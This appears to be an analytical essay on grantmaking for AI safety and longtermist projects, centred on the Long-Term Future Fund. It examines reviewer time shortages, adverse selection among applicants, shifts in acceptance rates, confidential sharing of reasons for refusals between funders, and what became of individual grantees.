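NSF's *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (2022) also found that a drop in proposals was the most often reported result across the agency, with only weak or mixed evidence of any effect on quality. The University of Houston repeated a report that proposals to NSF's biology programmes had halved over a decade while the success rate rose from 18% in 2011 to 36% in 2020. This often-cited drop is less convincing evidence, because biology abandoned deadlines only in 2018 (Charalambakis, 2024, *NSF BIO Shares Updates on ‘No Deadline’ Policy Metrics*), so the policy can't explain any fall before then.

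Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund may have quadrupled partly because its form was short. Someone writing a full scientific proposal with no deadline can put it off for months or decide to improve it first. The fund's form took less than an hour, so applicants had little to postpone. Interest in AI safety was also growing, and FTX's collapse left people looking for funding. The NSF's experience makes it less likely that rolling applications were the main cause of the growth, although Bergal reasonably believed they had brought in people who could not have waited for a funding round.

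The two funders also had very different reviewers. NSF programmes dropped deadlines partly to spread their staff's work evenly over the year, which helps people who do that work every day. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had planned around the peaks, and could no longer do so without deadlines. The NSF could also call on outside reviewers. In the 2021 financial year, more than 33,000 people wrote over 211,000 reviews of some 43,000 proposals, or about five per proposal. At the Long-Term Future Fund, each application got one review and a check by the chair.

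### Applicants the managers already knew

The fund's managers attributed their reliance on people they already knew to a lack of time. In 2019, Habryka wrote that one applicant's plan seemed good but that he couldn't assess the person without spending time he didn't have. He thought this probably explained why that round's grants favoured people the managers had dealt with before.

A reader objected that a fund should not employ managers who have no time to vet strangers, and that if it had to, they should judge proposals blind so that applicants they knew would have no advantage. Habryka replied that carefully vetting that round's hundred or so applications would have taken roughly two people working full-time for the month the round lasted. He argued that few people with a record of good judgement in the field were free to do that, and that insisting on full-time availability would make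 the decisions much worse.

The critic did not think two people working for a month was excessive for distributing almost $1 million. At the fund's later salaries, this would have cost about $20,000 to $40,000, at most 4% of the money. If qualified people would not take the job, the critic said, perhaps it paid too little or the fund should not be giving away so much. Habryka agreed that the field needed more people who could assess grants, but he doubted that moving the money elsewhere would help, because most other funders in effective altruism had even fewer evaluators per dollar.

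The problem persisted as the fund grew. In a 2023 reply to Bergal, a former manager wrote that colleagues had very little time, little training and a lot of power, and relied on personal networks and other people's impressions. According to the reply, they found it easy to fund members of the effective altruism and rationalist communities but were much less likely to spot promising people outside them. The former manager had left because of other duties after FTX collapsed, and decided not to return partly because they were sceptical of moving money within existing social circles with so little supervision.

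That testimony is credible because it counts against the speaker's own work, but the fund never published separate acceptance rates for applicants its managers knew and those they didn't. Some of the imbalance came from who applied. One manager looked quickly through about 200 applications and estimated that 50% to 60% of applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, so insiders would have received many of the grants even under blind review.

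Relying on acquaintances is also reasonable when a manager has only two hours. A manager who has worked with an applicant starts with months of evidence, and getting a trusted colleague's opinion takes five minutes. This puts good applicants without such connections at a disadvantage, though they most need a careful reading. They also have the most to gain from an open application form, and organizations that recruit through their own networks may overlook them too.

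The same former manager said that new organizations with large budgets, and projects with unfamiliar plans, took especially long to evaluate. Managers short of time therefore leaned towards individuals, or relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an organization. So a grant to an individual can be quicker to review than a grant to a new organization. Delegating to an organization saves reviewing time mainly when it already has a record that the funder can check.

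Reviewing also left the managers little time for other work. They rarely gave rejected applicants feedback, and they talked to each other so little that one could hardly say which grants were controversial. Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants because the managers were overwhelmed with evaluating applications. The fund published a database instead, which saved hours but gave outsiders less information for judging its decisions.

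### The 2019 argument over vetting

People were complaining about reviewing capacity before the fund grew. In *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), the forum user toonalfrink asked why effective altruism had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people but so few new organizations. Grantmakers might have judged the proposals too weak, or they might have had too few staff to assess them and made the safer choice of funding organizations they already knew. He thought both were true but stressed the lack of staff.

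His evidence was anecdotal. One start-up project reached the interview stage before the funder said it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project and relied heavily on references. Another project approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays. Delegated vetting would not have spared these founders the wait, because they wanted to build organizations, and a funder has to choose the organizations before those organizations can choose anyone else.

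Denise Melchin, a manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported work to strengthen the effective altruism movement, had seen the opposite. Her fund had just held its first open round, received fewer applications than she expected and had time to spare. It funded about a quarter of the applications, and she was confident that about half fell short. She often investigated the remaining borderline quarter further, but this only confirmed her first impression. She thought her area lacked mentoring and active outreach. A year later she reported that little had changed, with about 12 applications per round.

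Melchin's account shows that a fund can have spare reviewing time and still lack projects, but 12 applications are weak evidence about funds that receive hundreds. She also said other areas might differ. The Long-Term Future Fund already received about 100 applications in one round in 2019.

Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought toonalfrink was partly right. She wrote that grantmakers had already funded many of the easy cases and that each further grant took more effort. A promising applicant might have a vague idea and need help sharpening it, finding a team or choosing a better target. On this view, reading the application for another hour accomplishes little because the project isn't ready to fund. The grantmaker has to advise the applicant instead, which takes more skill than sorting applications.

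This matters for grants to individuals because a new employee can develop a half-formed idea with a manager, while someone applying alone can only get that help from the grantmaker, unless they find a mentor. If Zabel was right, the 2.3 hours in the table leave out much of what such applicants needed, and counting unread applications would understate the shortage.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that the shortage is of senior specialists' time, so hiring more staff at the funders would help less than one might expect. Grantmakers often have to consult specialists about ambitious AI alignment projects. Junior specialists hesitate to endorse these projects, which leaves the final judgement to a handful of senior people who are busy with other work.

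Another commenter replied that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the industries they invest in, and that most projects he had seen did not need deep specialist knowledge. Investors, like many funders in effective altruism, look mainly at the strength of the founders. This is a good argument for a project to run a training course, but a weaker one for a proposal to work on the mathematics of alignment, where a capable person can spend a year on a question that leads nowhere. Investors also learn from profits and losses, and grantmakers have no comparable measure.

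Bergal's later trouble with weaker hires supports Kulveit's view, as does the fund's job advertisement, which asked for a fairly deep understanding of technical AI alignment or another emerging scientific field. But both reflect what the existing managers believed about expertise, and no one compared the results of grants chosen by junior and senior evaluators.

### Grantmaking capacity in 2026

By 2026 there was far more money, and the complaint had grown louder. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, said the estimate took him 20 minutes and that he had low confidence in it. These people directed hundreds of millions of dollars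 in 2025, and he expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026.

Hazell said he had regularly seen his former employer reject or delay proposals that plausibly met its funding bar, because staff had no time to evaluate them properly. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that each new hire would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit unspent for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* similarly warns that new money might take years to deploy.

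All three sources have a stake in the claim. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, Hazell was encouraging people to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Hazell's account of delayed proposals is the strongest evidence, because he described what he had seen and was leaving the organization, but he didn't say how many proposals were delayed.

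One reader who was unconvinced by Muehlhauser's post divided an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. That seemed manageable, especially since many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if funded. Another reader pointed out that short grants to independent researchers take much more grantmaking time per person than grants to organizations.

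A reader who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for another funder asked why, if time was so scarce, Coefficient Giving did not give more to established organizations. He could name five that could absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that some groups wanted a wider range of donors, some could not use more money well enough to meet the bar, and others were waiting for staff to review them. Coefficient Giving did not have time to recheck every grantee's finances every few months. So reviewing time was still a problem when it funded organizations, even though each decision covered many more people.

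Coefficient Giving also closed an open call for proposals so that staff could look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them. Muehlhauser said this work took far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications. As long as a funder expects that recruiting founders is a better use of the next hour, it will be short of time for small applications however many people it hires.

Whether that expectation is right depends on how much good each dollar does and how scarce money is, as well as on dollars granted per hour. A grantmaker who grants $30 million in a 2,000-hour year averages $15,000 per hour, more than three times the Long-Term Future Fund's estimated $4,600. If both funders' grants are equally valuable per dollar and money is plentiful, the larger grants are the better use of a grantmaker's time. But if the small grants do four times as much good per dollar, an hour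 spent on them does more good. When money is short, as it was for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, money wasted on weak projects is also harder to replace than a grantmaker's time.

### Legal work and the fund's closure

Small grants also take administrative time. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund funded more than 250 projects in several countries, and the charity that housed it had to follow nonprofit law in each country. One manager recalled that the charity preferred not to make grants below about $2,000 because the work of processing them might outweigh the benefit. That minimum makes sense only if some of the paperwork is the same for any grant, so five stipends create more paperwork for the funder than one grant to a university lab that hires five students. The university still has to handle five contracts, but it has a payroll office for that.

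Parikh partly blamed this legal work for the fund's closure. Many of the grants he had been most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which by then was housing the fund again. Over time, he began choosing which grants to consider based on what the Centre could handle. He called this a reasonable trade-off for the Centre, but one he no longer wanted to make.

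His other main reason was that he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a new system for donors to fund projects together. The managers' expertise came from their other work, which eventually drew them away from the fund. Parikh was writing only for himself but believed that others shared some of his preferences.

When it came to spending billions of dollars well, he was less concerned about a shortage of "evaluator hours" than about whether people in AI safety could notice important considerations that others had underrated and act on them decisively. More hours would not help a funder that was overlooking the most important kind of project.

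Parikh disagrees with Hazell and Muehlhauser less than this suggests. Much of the work they wanted more staff for also consisted of looking for neglected projects, and Parikh agreed that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff who can work through applications and coordinate with the people who make the payments. Reviewing time could seriously constrain a fund making hundreds of $35,000 grants a year, even if it mattered less for the field's next billion dollars.

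## What grantmakers report about applicant quality

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes nine anonymized cases and is the most detailed public account of weak applications to the Long-Term Future Fund. Zhang, who posted it as Linch, drew most of the cases from his own work at the fund. He wanted to warn new grantmakers and rich donors that if a fairly well-known project has no funding, other grantmakers have quite possibly rejected it, sometimes for reasons they can't publish.

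In three of the cases, the application looked worse after some checking. An academic proposed a supposedly new line of research in a field none of the managers knew. Zhang asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that many people there already worked on it. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of a rarely represented academic discipline. An acquaintance from roughly that discipline told Zhang that the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the discipline's standards. A third application had endorsements and many buzzwords, but after careful reading the managers could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. If these applicants knew how weak their plans were, the cases fit Akerlof's account of a seller who knows more than the buyer. The cases don't show why the applicants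 wanted a grant instead of a job.

The fund had already paid two other applicants for research. One had produced no results, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. The other's results were so mediocre that the managers preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Zhang thought this was perhaps the most common reason for refusal on his list. Both cases support the worry that people who come back for renewals are worse than the grantees who move on. But Zhang didn't say how many returning grantees had done well, and the managers discovered both problems just by looking at what the last grant had produced.

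Two cases involved doubts about the applicant as a person. In the first, another grantmaker had refused the project and, when Zhang asked, described serious problems with the professional competence of its leader, who wanted to work in a sensitive field. Broecker modelled this channel among banks, where applicants rejected by one lender apply to the next. In the second, a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant, and Zhang investigated and found enough to refuse. He gives plagiarism, faked data, harm to colleagues and broken contracts as examples of such findings. This is also hidden information, which an employer who relied on a CV and an interview might also have missed.

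Donors could also create the problem themselves. Several told one of the fund's managers that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would pay for it and they could do so faster. The manager found that the fund had already refused some of these projects, and doubted that others would have met its bar. The donors could have checked with the fund by email.

In the remaining case, Zhang's caution proved unnecessary. He had minor concerns about an applicant's history and tried to look into them, but another grantmaker had already funded the person, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure none of his worries had come true. He presented the case as an example of how much can be lost by being too cautious.

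Zhang chose the cases partly because they involved possible harm or were otherwise interesting, so they are not a representative sample of what the fund refused. He wrote that the fund mainly refused projects because the expected results did not justify the cost. Many of the listed projects later got money from other grantmakers or private donors, who knew less about them than the fund that had turned them down. The list is therefore good evidence that refused projects circulate among funders. It does not compare the fund's applicants with job applicants, and small organizations can also overstate their novelty or disappoint an earlier funder.

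Individuals asking for small sums may even be less affected by this kind of selection. A participant in a later forum discussion advised donors to worry most when the sum is large, the person or organization has been around for a while, or the project is risky. Large funders are more likely to have never noticed small projects. By this reasoning, a newcomer who asks for $40,000 is less likely than an established group that asks for $400,000 to have already been refused by another funder without the donor knowing.

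### What a refusal reveals

A new funder usually can't tell whether earlier funders never saw a project or refused it for good reasons, bad reasons, or lack of fit. One of Zhang's readers observed that the meaning of a refusal depends on how common each reason is. If the applicant is unsuitable, every funder should refuse. If the proposal was poor, the applicant may since have improved it. If the project didn't fit the first funder, it may fit the next one better. If the first funder ran out of money, its refusal is no evidence against the applicant. The reader asked whether anyone knew the proportions, and nobody answered.

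Running out of money was common in 2023. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar because it didn't know how much it would raise. A funder who met one of those applicants a few months later would have been wrong to assume that the fund's managers had found a flaw.

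### Acceptance rates

Acceptance rates cover every applicant, unlike the nine selected cases, but a change in the rate may not reflect a change in applicant quality. By Bergal's counts in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund accepted 16% of applications in 2020 and 30% in the year to March 2023, while the number of applications quadrupled. If growth had mainly brought in weaker applicants, the rate should have fallen, other things being equal, but other things also changed, as the table shows.

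| Period | Applications | Share accepted | Share accepted, leaving out those rejected at a glance | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 16% | not published | 2.5 late in the year |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 30% | not published | 2.0, then 2.5 from November |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | not published | 37.4% | 50.0% | 2.0, then 2.5 from November |
| 2023 | about 911 | about 22% | not published | 2.5, then 2.9 from July |
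| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 2.5, then 2.9, then lower again |

The 30% and the 37.4% cover nearly the same months, so the fund must have counted applications differently. One manager explained that the 2023 figure included withdrawn applications in the total but not among the grants. People often withdraw because another funder has paid them, so the manager guessed that these applications were better than average. Counting them as failures makes the pool look worse than it was.

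A lower bar explains some of the rise after 2020. By 2022 an application needed a score of only 2.0, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that the higher bar they adopted in November would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. If the fund had required 2.5 throughout the year to March 2023, it would have accepted roughly 22% to 25% of applications. That is still more than 16%, which could mean that applicants had improved or that managers scored more generously when money was plentiful. One manager had warned in 2020 that scores from different periods were not directly comparable.

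The later fall to 19.3% is no better evidence of decline, because a shortage of money explains at least part of it. The managers called that period's applications unusually good, though they were asking for donations at the time, which is a reason for some scepticism. But they also rejected a smaller share of applications at a glance, about 19% compared with the roughly 25% implied by the two acceptance rates for January 2022 to April 2023. If hopeless applications had become more common, that share should have risen, unless the managers had become slower to dismiss them. One manager did think that spam had increased.

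Comparing acceptance rates across funds is even less informative. The fund financed by FTX's founders accepted around 4% of its applications in 2022, yet the same manager thought its bar had, if anything, been substantially lower than the Long-Term Future Fund's in 2023. A fund with a low bar can still reject almost everyone if enough people with unsuitable projects apply.

So acceptance rates don't show whether quality declined. Bergal, who saw more of the applications than most, had no particular reason to think that the fund's grants had become worse. Parikh did not mention applicant quality when he gave his reasons for closing the fund in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

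#### More good applications in a weaker pool

The share of good applications can be misleading because it can fall while their number rises. One of the fund's managers reported such a case in 2020. After the fund began to advertise more, its latest round brought a record number of applications that the managers rated as good (a score of at least 2.0, when a grant required 2.5). The number was some 20% to 50% above the long-term trend, but the percentage of good applications fell. The manager was pleased but wanted to avoid indiscriminate outreach, because somebody had to read the extra applications.

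Whether such a change helps a fund depends on how well its reviewers can tell good applicants from bad ones. Suppose advertising turns a round of 50 applications, 20 of them good, into a round of 100 with 27 good. Reviewers who approve 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones would have made 16 good grants and 6 bad ones before the advertising, and would make about 22 good grants and 15 bad ones after it. Perfect reviewers would make seven more good grants and no bad ones, and the only downside would be the time spent reading the other 43 added applications.

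The same manager thought many suitable people never applied because they felt awkward asking for money or underestimated their abilities. When another manager later published rough success rates, a prospective applicant replied that they would have guessed a figure ten times lower. In the Indonesian trial, by contrast, richer families stayed away because they correctly expected to fail the test. If researchers underestimate their chances as badly as this applicant did, those who don't apply to a fund may be modest rather than weak, and the applicants are partly selected for confidence.

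### What borderline applicants looked like

The fund's own descriptions of borderline cases give a better idea of its individual applicants. Zhang and Parikh's hypothetical software engineer comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). In an aside in the same post, Zhang described a common type of real application that was neither an obvious acceptance nor an obvious rejection for the managers.

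The applicant is about to graduate or has just graduated from a leading university, and wants to do independent research for six to twelve months. A fairly prominent researcher may be mentoring them and excited about the project, but the fund's managers and advisers are not. Or the applicant wants to take an introductory course in AI safety, or to read and think about which global risks matter most before choosing a career. They have been to some effective altruism events and seem more competent than average, "but nothing exceptional". Zhang thought the median application of this kind fell a little below the bar of 2.5 and just above the earlier bar of 2.0. A stronger record or signs of unusual dedication would raise his opinion, and signs of deceit or reckless independent action would lower it.

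Invented examples in the post show how much the standard depended on the fund's budget. With only $100,000 to spend in six months, the fund might have paid $55,000 for a year of independent research by a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science. With $5 million, it might also have funded nine months of work by a gifted master's graduate working with a senior researcher. With $7.5 million, which corresponded to the bar before November 2022, it might also have given $85,000 to a computer scientist who had produced little with an earlier grant to learn about AI safety.

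Three months later, the managers published ten more examples, this time of applicants they had narrowly refused. They invented the details but based each example on one to three real applications. One applicant was a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies, who asked for half his previous salary while he retrained. Another had done fairly well with an earlier grant and had two workshop papers, one of which placed in the top three in a competition at a leading machine learning conference. One manager said the applications just above the bar looked much the same.

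In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another nine borderline cases without revealing which it had funded. They include a researcher with publications at major machine learning conferences who wanted $60,000 for six months, and an international lawyer who needed $25,000 to finish a book for Yale University Press. One applicant had a full-time job in industry and wanted $6,000 to do interpretability research (working out what happens inside an AI model) at weekends.

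These people do not look unemployable. The engineer had held good jobs for years, and the weekend researcher still had one. But the managers published the lists to attract donations, so they had an incentive to make the projects sound appealing. The fund also accepted only a fifth to a third of applications in this period, so its borderline applicants were well above the average applicant. The new graduate with nothing exceptional on their CV fits the objection to independent grants better, although they may simply be too inexperienced for anyone to judge.

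A reader asked Parikh whether the fund ever offered people smaller stipends than they had requested, to make a borderline project worth funding. Parikh replied that it did so fairly regularly, but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive. This is a grantmaker's impression without any figures, but it contradicts the simplest version of the objection, in which people apply for grants because nobody else will pay them.

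Habryka also worried about applicants who wanted a grant because they expected little supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he explained that he usually set stipends about 30% below industry pay, because much lower stipends would lose talented people to industry and higher ones might lead to these "grifter problems". An organization would attract fewer such people, because a manager would notice the lack of progress. In economic terms, moral hazard causes adverse selection here, since the chance to slack off after the grant draws in the people most inclined to do so. Of the concerns the fund's managers raised, this one is the most specific to independent grants as opposed to salaried jobs. Habryka gave it as a reason for his pay policy and did not say how many such applicants he had met.

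### When a few successes outweigh many failures

Austin Chen, who worked on Manifund, a platform that lets regrantors award money at their own discretion, doubted that adverse selection deserved much attention from funders. In a reply to Linch's post, he said he thought grants for the long-term future were less like university admissions than like investments in very young companies. A university cares about average quality because weak students harm its reputation and their classmates, whereas an investor can tolerate 99 failures if the hundredth company is Facebook. Chen admitted that the results of grants were much harder to measure than those of investments, and that a good average might help with fundraising.

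Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do harm. A fund might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing who puts people off the cause, or it might fund someone with poor judgement about publishing dangerous information. Funding Zhang's applicant with integrity problems might also have done harm.

Chen agreed that harm mattered but thought its weight depended on the distribution of results, and gave two invented lists of 100 projects:

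- One project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 are worth about zero. Funding all of them gives a total of 1000 − 400 = +600.
- Two projects are worth +1000 each, three are worth −1000 each, and the other 95 are worth about zero. The total is now 2000 − 3000 = −1000.

Chen thought that funding everything still works well when results look like the first list, and that careful filtering matters a lot when they look like the second. His arithmetic also extends to a review that catches every harmful project but rejects each successful one with probability *q*. For the first list, the expected total after review is 1000 × (1 − *q*), which beats the +600 from funding everything only if *q* is below 40%. A review that rejected half of the successful projects would lose more value than it saved by stopping the harmful ones. For the second list, any such review is better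 than funding everything, since even rejecting every project gives zero instead of −1000.

Neither total includes the cost of the grants. At $40,000 each, 100 grants cost $4 million, so the +600 would be a bargain only if each unit of value were worth well over $6,700. Chen's comparison also leaves out the money that reviewing saves by removing some of the 95 projects that achieve nothing.

Chen himself thought that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that they often don't look promising at first. His example was Manifold, the prediction-market company he co-founded. It had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied to a grants programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and two other programmes turned it down, but Alexander funded it. One surviving company, chosen by its own co-founder, is weak evidence of how projects turn out in general. Zhang recommended a $200,000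 grant to Manifold in 2022, and a year later he was unsure of the grant's value.

The Long-Term Future Fund's voting rule put some of Chen's reasoning into practice. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because a single enthusiast is more likely to spot a great project than a group whose members are all mildly pleased. In one such case, it gave $99,330 to a small nonprofit that maintained websites for the AI safety field, although two of the managers who had studied the application closely weren't convinced. The rule assumes that the unconvinced managers expect wasted money at worst, not harm. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* similarly advises grantmakers short of time to take chances with little investigation, unless the project could do serious damage.

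Zhang's cases divide along this line. Unoriginal research, unrigorous research and research that never appears mostly waste the grant, and Chen has a reasonable answer to those cases. His answer is weaker for the incompetent leader in a sensitive field or the applicant who fakes data. The forum participant who expected small projects to go unnoticed also thought that paying one person to do a project usually carries little risk of harm, but that putting the same person in charge of an organization is "a different story". If that is right, a funder can tolerate more mistakes when it pays individuals than when it backs the founders of new organizations.

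### Sharing the reasons for a refusal

If refused projects circulate because the next funder doesn't know what the last one found, the obvious remedy is for funders to share their findings. Alexander asked why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for asking each other about applicants. Zhang replied that they were working on one for the main funders in the field. Parikh added that the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes fairly regularly for about a year, but that data protection made this hard for most applications.

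Chen thought checking with other funders was worthwhile only for grants above about $50,000, because each check interrupts another grantmaker and delays the applicant's answer until the slowest reply arrives. Funders that work in rounds can send a colleague 40 names at once, but a fund with rolling applications has to ask about them one at a time. Manifund had checked with other funders on only two of its roughly 20 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was well under $50,000, so by Chen's rule funders would seldom have consulted each other about a typical individual applicant.

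There were also ethical objections to sharing criticism of applicants privately. Zhang had given several reasons for not publishing why a fund had rejected someone. Some information was confidential, a public explanation could humiliate someone with much less power than the fund, other funders might copy a highly subjective judgement, and promising people might stop applying. A commenter called Yellow argued that these reasons applied equally to sharing the information privately, and that some became stronger because applicants can't reply to criticism they have never heard. Yellow thought that funders should publicly expose faked data or plagiarism and usually judge the rest for themselves. In Yellow's view, someone who had failed to deliver on one small grant deserved a fresh start with another funder, as in any other profession. Yellow accepted private warnings only in rare cases, such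 as when an applicant had failed to deliver several times.

Yellow's position protects applicants from gossip, but it means a funder whose grantee produced nothing with a small grant would keep quiet, and the next funder might lose its money in the same way. Publishing every serious suspicion is not realistic either, because much of what Zhang learned was too uncertain to publish, even though it was too worrying to ignore.

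Zhang and another commenter, Tiresias, agreed that a funder should not tell others that a proposal had fallen below its bar, but should pass on reasonably well-verified problems of character. Zhang would also withhold his opinion of published work, which other funders could read for themselves, and anything an applicant had told him in confidence, such as a family tragedy that had interrupted a project. He would share his opinion of work that only he had seen.

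Tiresias and Zhang disagreed about whether to share outside experts' opinions with other funders. Tiresias thought each funder should find its own expert. Zhang wanted to pass on what his expert had told him, because he doubted other busy grantmakers would have time to discover, for instance, that a supposedly novel method was standard in its field.

Zhang's distinctions keep some of the benefit of having several funders, because a funder that hears a specific fact can check it and still disagree. If it hears only that others refused someone, it is likely to copy their mistakes, and the applicant loses an independent second chance. Sharing concerns is still risky, as Zhang's own false alarm shows. If he had passed on his concerns before the other grantmaker decided, a project that apparently went well might never have been funded.

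Another commenter was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling each other things they would not tell the applicant. Zhang said that the fund did not usually give reasons in this much detail, and that he had once written fairly elaborate feedback before others talked him out of sending it. He would have liked to do more if the fund had three times its reviewing capacity. Chen suggested a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read, since he would be happy to publish 97% of what he thought about applicants. Such a channel would leave out the remaining 3%, which would presumably include the suspicions about honesty and competence that other funders most need to hear.

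## How funded individuals turned out

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out what became of the grants in the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce results. Most of the sample came from the second round, in which the fund awarded $875,150 to 21 grantees (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). Sempere rated 23 grants and left out another five, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest.

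| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If the six that Sempere couldn't assess all succeeded, the success rate would be 74%. Among the 17 he could assess, it was 65%. With so few grants, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Sempere gave a success rate of 30% to 40% without explaining it. Treating the five grants he left out as failures would give a rate of 39% by number of grants and 33% by money.

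The six unassessed grants made up 36% of the money and were, on average, more than 50% larger than the ones he could rate. The follow-up is therefore least informative about the larger grants.

### What one rater could establish

Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He aimed to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time, and mostly did not contact the grantees. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved what the managers' published reasons led him to expect, or something about as valuable.

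Sempere published only two of the individual assessments. The fund had given Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about seven cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor.

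Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but he doesn't speak Russian and relied largely on Matyuhin's account.

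A search like this can confirm that a project produced something visible, but it is much less reliable for identifying failures. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of visible results as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of the grantees, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A search also can't show what a grantee would have done without the money. Miles already earned about $12,000 a year from supporters and might have made some of the same videos anyway.

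Sempere kept the other 21 ratings private, so readers can't check them. He thought a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the verdict was wrong. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it useful. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the exercise, was a guest manager at the fund in early 2021, so the exercise was not entirely independent of the fund.

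The ratings measure results against expectations, so a modest project that went to plan gets the same rating as an ambitious one that went to plan. Of the 17 assessed grants, six did better than expected, five did about as expected and six did worse. One reader thought this showed that the managers had judged their grants' chances well. Another thought results this good meant the fund was taking too little risk. Sempere found the success rate disappointing but acknowledged that it might suit a fund looking for a few big successes. All three readings are possible because the ratings don't show how much good the best grant did. A commenter suggested that Roam, a note-taking company he thought the fund had supported in that period, might belong in a higher category of its own.

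#### Individuals and organizations

Sempere said individuals had done better than organizations, although the sample contained few organizations. Most of the individuals pursuing a line of research had produced visible results. The others seemed to have had vaguer plans, but he suspected that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed. Conferences and workshops had generally taken place as promised.

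This is mildly encouraging for direct vetting. If independent grants went mainly to people no organization would sensibly hire, most of the researchers should have had little to show after two years. But the 23 rated grants are less than 3% of the 820 or more the fund eventually made, and they date from when it was smaller and had different managers. Only one of the rated grants paid for someone to learn the skills for a new field. Such career-transition grants later became common, and the follow-up can't show how they turned out.

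It seemed to Sempere that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do had done significantly better. A colleague who had read the private version agreed and found few surprises in it. The colleague thought that anyone who regularly read the two forums could have guessed most of the results from the grantees' past work.

If that is right, a manager can quickly get much of the benefit of vetting by looking up an applicant's earlier work, and the long interviews that Habryka thought necessary matter mainly for newcomers. Sempere saw a drawback to relying on experience, which is that it favours people who first work unpaid to prove themselves. Someone who can't afford six unpaid months will look riskier, whatever their ability.

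### What the fund knew about its own results

In a December 2020 question session, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said that grantees had to report how they had spent the money. The managers also reviewed the work of people who reapplied, and informally looked back at grants that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly. One manager wanted to be more systematic but said many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation.

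The managers did not formally forecast what a grant would achieve. Habryka had tried forecasting at LessWrong and found that writing a useful set of predictions took him at least five to ten hours, more than the fund spent reviewing many of its applications. Another manager said the fund would like to know whether one enthusiastic manager's judgement was a better guide than general approval. It already had the scores from its votes, so it could check by looking at old grants on which managers had disagreed.

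Informal judgements of the April 2019 grants differed. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, said that some of them weren't good and that some of the public criticism had been correct, but he wouldn't name the grants for fear of harming the recipients. A donor in the same session said that several grants they had been suspicious of now looked good. These opinions are hard to weigh without knowing which grants they refer to, but they suggest that first impressions of unusual projects were often wrong.

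The fund later made far more grants than one person could check with quick searches. Bergal and colleagues counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. They also reported that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant. Without a public account of a grant's purpose, an outsider can't use Sempere's method to judge whether it succeeded.

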